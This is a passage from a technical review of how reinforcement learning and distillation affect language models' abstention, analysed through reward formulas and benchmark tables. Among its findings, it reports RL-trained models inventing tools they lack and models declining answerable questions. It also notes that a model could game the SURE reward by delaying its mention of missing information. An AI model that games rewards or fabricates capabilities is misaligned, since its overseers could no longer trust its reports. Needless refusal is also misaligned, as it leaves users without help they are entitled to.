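$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

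For a question that π₀ gets right a quarter of the time, the distance is about 1.39 nats. Training with a correctness reward moves the model roughly towards this solution. A student that imitates a teacher could move much further from π₀ while learning to answer the same question.

Staying close to the original model doesn't protect abstention, though, because a very small move can remove it. A model that abstains on a question with probability a can stop abstaining on it entirely by moving only ln(1/(1 − a)) nats. That is 0.36 nats for a model that abstains 30% of the time, and the fall from 30% to 8% in Song and colleagues' Qwen instruct model could take as little as 0.15. Learning to solve hard problems can move a model several times as far as losing most of its abstentions does.

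Kini and colleagues measured KL divergence for three 1.5B models, each against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Prompts | DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news questions | 8.5 | 12.3 | 294.3 |
| Harmless moral questions | 19.3 | 26.6 | 409.6 |
| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 345.7 | 357.4 | 474.2 |

The RL-trained model, DeepScaleR, is closest to the instruct model in every row, as expected from the argument. But it had gone through distillation before RL, so its distance from the instruct model includes the effects of both. RL evidently didn't move it further away, but these figures don't show how far RL alone would have moved it.

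Distance also fails to predict lost abstention here. DeepScaleR and R1-Distill-Qwen moved least on the news questions and abstained about half as often as the instruct model. The s1.1 model moved much further and had the highest refusal rate. One reason may be that most of the distance lies in the reasoning. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{response}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{trace}) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{trace}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{answer}\mid\text{trace})\big].$$

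Each token in a long reasoning trace adds a little divergence, so the trace can contribute hundreds of nats, while the choice between answering and abstaining contributes less than one.

Yao and colleagues tested a simpler version of the forgetting explanation by measuring how much training changed each model's weights. The table shows the average absolute change in weights, multiplied by 100, beside the change in TriviaQA accuracy.

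| Model | Route | Weight change | TriviaQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 0.004 | −20.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation only | 0.159 | +1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation only | 0.337 | −5.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | Supervised, then RL | 1.153 | +2.7 |

Distillation changed R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's weights about 84 times as much as RL changed DeepMath-Zero's, yet DeepMath-Zero lost far more accuracy. GLM-Z1-32B's weights changed the most, and its accuracy improved. These results support the claim that RL changes a model's weights less than distillation does, but not the claim that the model therefore loses less accuracy. Four models of different sizes and families can't settle whether smaller changes lead to smaller losses, and a small change to important weights can alter behaviour more than a large change spread over the rest. The paper also contradicts itself, since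 its conclusion suggests that the smaller updates may explain the hallucinations.

*The Reasoning Trap* suggests why staying close to the original model on the training problems may not be enough. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on grade-school mathematics, then compared its internal activations with those of the original model on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests for missing tools. An RL-trained model can evidently stay close to its starting model on the questions it was trained on while drifting on others. The researchers didn't report the same measure for ordinary conversation, so the drift may not be specific to tool requests.

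RL probably taught the model to act whether or not it can, rather than making it forget how to decline. General forgetting should also have weakened other habits from instruction training, but these hardly changed. After RL with written reasoning on tool-use problems, the model almost always invented a tool when the one it needed was missing, yet its scores on two tests of following instructions fell only from 62.4% to 59.8% and from 60.8% to 59.4%. Its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

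## Teaching abstention back by each route

Song and colleagues restored abstention under RL in three of their four models by replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones. Later studies have tried the same fix with distillation, RL and a mixture of the two, and their results help show whether either method inherently harms abstention.

### Both methods on one 3B model

*Abstain-R1* comes closest to a matched comparison. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, in two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce reasoning traces and answers that DeepSeek-V3 had written for about 4,600 questions from 12 of the *AbstentionBench* datasets. Roughly half of the questions were unanswerable, and for these the prompt required V3 to abstain, then ask for the missing information or name it. In the second stage, the researchers ran GRPO for 100 steps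 on problems from SUM, Song and colleagues' dataset. About 30% of these problems were unanswerable.

A valid format earned 1 point on any problem. The rest of the reward depended on the problem:

$$r_{\text{answerable}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer} \\ -1 & \text{"I don't know"} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{unanswerable}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{"I don't know" and the right explanation} \\ 0.3 & \text{"I don't know" alone} \\ 0 & \text{anything else} \end{cases}$$

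A 3B verifier model compared each explanation with a reference. It was strict, accepting 61 of 174 sampled explanations for SUM problems, while OpenAI's stronger o4-mini accepted 153.

The table gives results in percent on the paper's own test of about 2,900 questions. "Explained" is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained and correctly named the problem.

| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: explained |
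|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| None, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| V3 traces only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| GRPO only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| V3 traces, then GRPO | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| No unanswerable problems | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| V3 traces for the GRPO problems too | 47.1 | 24.1 | 78.4 | 63.6 |

Imitating V3 and training with GRPO each raised abstention from 9.4% to more than 50% on their own, so neither method necessarily destroys it. The model trained only with GRPO rarely gave good explanations, probably because it seldom produced one during training that the verifier would accept. Imitating V3 gave the model a starting point for producing them.

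The rows for V3 traces only and GRPO only can't be used to rank the methods, because the two stages used different questions. The last row gives a fairer comparison, because V3 also wrote traces for the GRPO problems, and the team fine-tuned the small model on everything for as many iterations as the GRPO run. This model abstained on 10 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than the two-stage model, but got 10 points fewer of the answerable ones right. On this one model, distillation therefore restored more abstention than RL did, but led to fewer correct answers.

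GRPO on answerable problems alone probably cut abstention from 51.9% to 4.4%, reversing most of what imitation had taught. This assumes that the model first learned from V3's abstentions, which the paper's label doesn't make clear. It probably did, because when it abstained, it gave the right explanation 70% of the time, about as often as the model trained only on V3's traces (71%) and far more often than the untrained model (6%). But the reward discouraged abstention more than an ordinary correctness reward would, because "I don't know" earned less than a wrong answer.

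The untrained model's 9.4% abstention rate may understate its ability to abstain. It declined answerable questions at twice that rate, and it abstained on 82.3% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. Five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised its rate to 59.2% without any training. Much of the reported 58.7-point gain may therefore come from eliciting a response the model could already give. On SelfAware and Abstain-QA, two benchmarks outside the training data, the two-stage model gained only 9 and 10 points. The team also chose its fine-tuning checkpoint by performance on part of the test set, which favours the runs that include V3's traces.

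### Rewarding a model for stopping when it finds the gap

The 3B model was an ordinary chat model before this training. Tsvilodub and colleagues worked with models that already reasoned at length: three of about 4 billion parameters, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They had found that these models usually noticed missing information early and then kept writing. Their GRPO reward, called SURE, penalises the text after that point:

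$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A language model judges each sentence to find k. If a model notes the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40, its reward is 0.625. Abstaining after sentence 12 would raise the reward to 0.917, and guessing after sentence 40 would lower it to 0.125.

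About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. The team compared SURE with a reward for accuracy alone and a reward that subtracted a penalty for every token beyond a minimum length. The table gives average trace lengths in tokens across the four models and the change in accuracy on answerable questions in percentage points.

| Reward | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | Change in accuracy |
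|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 |

All three rewards raised abstention. The paper's results section reports an average gain of 17.5 points, while its abstract reports 14.7% for SURE, and the difference is not explained. SURE shortened traces by 44% overall and reduced accuracy much less than the plain length penalty did.

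The accuracy-only reward is more informative about the cause of lost abstention, because it also restored abstention but shortened traces on unanswerable questions by only 7%. As o1's results had already suggested, a model can reason at length and still abstain often, though long reasoning could still contribute to guessing.

A model could exploit SURE by mentioning the missing information later, which would raise k without shortening the trace. The researchers didn't see this happen. The three smaller models mentioned the missing information at about the same point as before, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B mentioned it earlier.

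An experiment with people inspired the reward. The team analysed results from 83 participants, who took about as long to respond to unanswerable questions as to answerable ones. They recognised most of the unanswerable questions but, like models, sometimes answered one, often after making a specific assumption. A model that abstained on every unanswerable question would therefore exceed the human standard.

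### When the student writes and the teacher scores

Distillation can also be on-policy, where the student writes each response and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student a signal at every token, while RL with a correctness reward gives it one reward at the end.

Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, added a second teacher that performs worse than the student. For each of the student's 16 most probable next tokens, they check whether the student's probability lies between those of the two teachers, with a margin of at least 0.05 on each side. If it does, the token v contributes to the loss

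$$\ell = -\sum_{v} q(v)\,\tanh\!\left(\ln\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(v)}{p_{\text{weak}}(v)}\right),$$

where q is the student's current probability. Suppose that a response is about to abstain or answer, and that the strong teacher gives the abstaining token a probability of 0.6, the student 0.3 and the weak teacher 0.1. The tanh term is about +0.95, so training makes abstention more likely. If the weak teacher strongly prefers an invented answer and the strong teacher doesn't, the term is negative and training makes that answer less likely.

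They tested the method on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the passage sometimes doesn't contain the answer. The Qwen3 student had 1.7 billion parameters, and its teachers had 4 billion and 0.6 billion. The Llama student had 3 billion, and its teachers had 8 billion and 1 billion. In the table, "abstained" is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. "Exact" is an estimate of the percentage of answerable questions on which the model's answer exactly matched a reference answer. The estimate assumes that the published overall score averages both kinds of question, as is standard for SQuAD 2.0. About half of the test questions are unanswerable.

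| Model | Qwen3: abstained | Qwen3: exact | Llama: abstained | Llama: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 55.7 | 64.6 | 46.2 | 62.2 |
| Weak teacher | 30.6 | 39.4 | 8.5 | 24.7 |
| Strong teacher | 62.3 | 74.4 | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 69.9 | 73.0 | 68.2 | 63.2 |
| Contrastive version | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 64.9 |

The contrastive students reached 71.59% and 73.04%, above their strong teachers' 62.32% and 69.50%. The students also answered more of the answerable questions correctly than before, so they didn't gain abstention just by declining more questions of every kind. But Hou and colleagues don't report how often the students declined answerable questions, and better answers to other answerable questions could hide some needless abstention.

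#### What it means to surpass the teacher

The Qwen3 student's abstention rate ended 9 points above its teacher's, whereas a student that merely copied its teacher's rate should end between its own starting rate and the teacher's. Ordinary on-policy distillation with only the strong teacher also overshot by almost 8 points, so the weak teacher can't fully explain this.

The choice of questions probably contributed. Hou and colleagues kept a question only if the strong teacher got it right at least once in eight attempts and the weak teacher never did. If the strong teacher abstains on an unanswerable question 5% of the time, it has only a 34% chance of abstaining at least once in eight attempts. If it abstains half the time, the chance is over 99%. The filter therefore removed many questions on which the strong teacher nearly always guesses, so the student learned mostly from questions on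 which that teacher abstains more often.

The run with the most V3 traces in *Abstain-R1* had a similar result, with an abstention rate of 78.4% compared with 58.4% for V3. The prompts used to generate the training responses required V3 to abstain on unanswerable questions, while the test prompt only allowed abstention, which may explain why the student abstained more than V3. A teacher's usual abstention rate can therefore be a poor guide to its student's when developers control the questions or the prompts. Their choices can also lower abstention, for example when the training set contains only answers.

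These results are consistent with students inheriting some behavior from their teachers. Ordinary on-policy distillation moved the Llama student from 46.2% to within 2 points of its teacher, as copying would predict. Each student had only one strong teacher, so the experiment can't show how a more or less cautious teacher would have changed it. The models ran with their long-reasoning mode off, so it is unclear whether the method would help a student that writes thousands of tokens before answering.

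### Better judgement or a lower bar

A model can abstain on more unanswerable questions because it recognises them better, or because it declines more questions of every kind. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, tested which was happening with 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The unanswerable questions concern features documented after March 2025. One example is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The models received five passages from an older copy of the game's wiki, which in this example cover other kinds of horse armour.

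Three of the tested models were trained specifically to abstain: the finished *Abstain-R1* model and two sizes of Trust-Align, which its developers trained by preference optimisation to answer only from retrieved documents. All three abstained on more unanswerable questions than their starting models did, but also attempted fewer answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The search system failed to retrieve the relevant passage for 9% of the answerable questions, so failed retrieval cannot explain most of the model's refusals to answer them.

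Thakur and colleagues conclude that the training moved the three models along the existing trade-off between caution and helpfulness, not beyond it. That conclusion may be too favorable to Trust-Align 3B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, had a correct abstention rate of 87.7% and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions. It is a different and presumably much larger model, but the comparison shows how little can be concluded from the high abstention rate alone.

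#### Separating the two

A standard measure from signal detection theory separates recognition from general caution. Assume that each question gives the model some degree of suspicion, that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for answerable and unanswerable questions, and that the model abstains above a fixed bar. The distance between the two curves is then

$$d' = z(\text{share of unanswerable declined}) - z(\text{share of answerable declined}),$$

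where z converts a share into the matching point on the standard bell curve. Lowering the bar raises both shares and leaves d′ unchanged. Better recognition raises d′. The next table applies this to results from *Abstain-R1*, including runs that varied the penalty for declining an answerable problem.

| Model or run | Unanswerable declined (%) | Answerable declined (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, no penalty | 82.4 | 36.2 | 1.3 |
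| Both stages, penalty of 0.5 | 63.9 | 22.8 | 1.1 |
| Both stages, penalty of 1 | 68.1 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| V3 traces only | 51.9 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| GRPO only | 65.1 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| No unanswerable problems | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2 | 8.5 | 1.4 |

Removing the penalty raised correct abstention by 14 points without improving recognition. The reward explains why. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, p the chance of answering correctly if it is answerable, f the penalty for needless abstention and c the reward for a justified one. Abstaining earns more on average when

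$$u > \frac{p+f}{p+f+c}.$$

With p at 0.5 and c at 1, the bar is 60% for a penalty of 1, 50% for a penalty of 0.5 and 33% for no penalty. The results follow this only roughly, since the model trained with a penalty of 0.5 abstained less on unanswerable questions than the one trained with a penalty of 1.

Some of the training did improve recognition. The untrained 3B model with five examples in its prompt has a d′ of 1.0, compared with 1.5 for the model trained with GRPO alone. GRPO alone did slightly better on this measure than the full two-stage training, but it rarely taught the model to explain what was missing. However, the test questions resemble the training questions, and *Minecraft* is a harder test of whether the improvement carries over.

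Training without unanswerable problems nearly eliminated abstention but left d′ at 0.9, close to the 1.0 of the model trained only on V3's traces. The 0.9 is a rough estimate because the model declined so few answerable questions. R1 and V3, which share a base model, have the same d′, though R1 declines fewer questions of both kinds. On Abstain-QA, R1 abstained on 9.1% of unanswerable questions and V3 on 31.2%, but R1's d′ was no lower. R1's training may have raised its threshold for abstaining without making it worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which would fit the doubts that Fan and colleagues found in its traces.

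#### Switching the reasoning off

Thakur and colleagues also ran 13 models with reasoning on and off. Without retrieved passages, turning it off raised correct abstention by 14 points on average, with no change to the weights. Where models abstained with reasoning off but not with it on, just over half of the answers they gave with reasoning on claimed that the item in question doesn't exist. Thakur and colleagues don't count such a claim as abstention, since the model can't know what the developers have added to the game, but a more lenient judge might.

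When models were given retrieved passages, the average effect of reasoning on correct abstention nearly disappeared. Reasoning raised it by an average of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount for the other seven. Turning reasoning off is therefore an unreliable way to restore abstention, and the harm from reasoning depends on both the model and the evidence it is given.

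### Why a repair doesn't reveal the cause

Tsvilodub and colleagues used RL to restore abstention in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model DeepSeek had made by distillation alone. Their result shows that a new reward can overcome the model's tendency to answer instead of abstaining. It can't show whether that tendency came from the teacher, the choice of training questions or the fine-tuning itself.

Five examples in a prompt also raised abstention sharply in the 3B model, but this doesn't imply that a lack of examples had damaged it. That model and the Llama student in Hou and colleagues' experiment were ordinary chat models that hadn't had the reasoning training usually blamed for the loss of abstention, so training taught them to abstain without undoing any known damage.

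Both RL and imitation of a stronger model can raise abstention, so a loss under either must depend on the reward, the questions or the training text. Only experiments that cause the loss by changing one of these can show which matters. The run in *Abstain-R1* without unanswerable problems comes close to this for RL. The paper has no matching distillation run, which would train the small model on V3's traces for the answerable questions alone.
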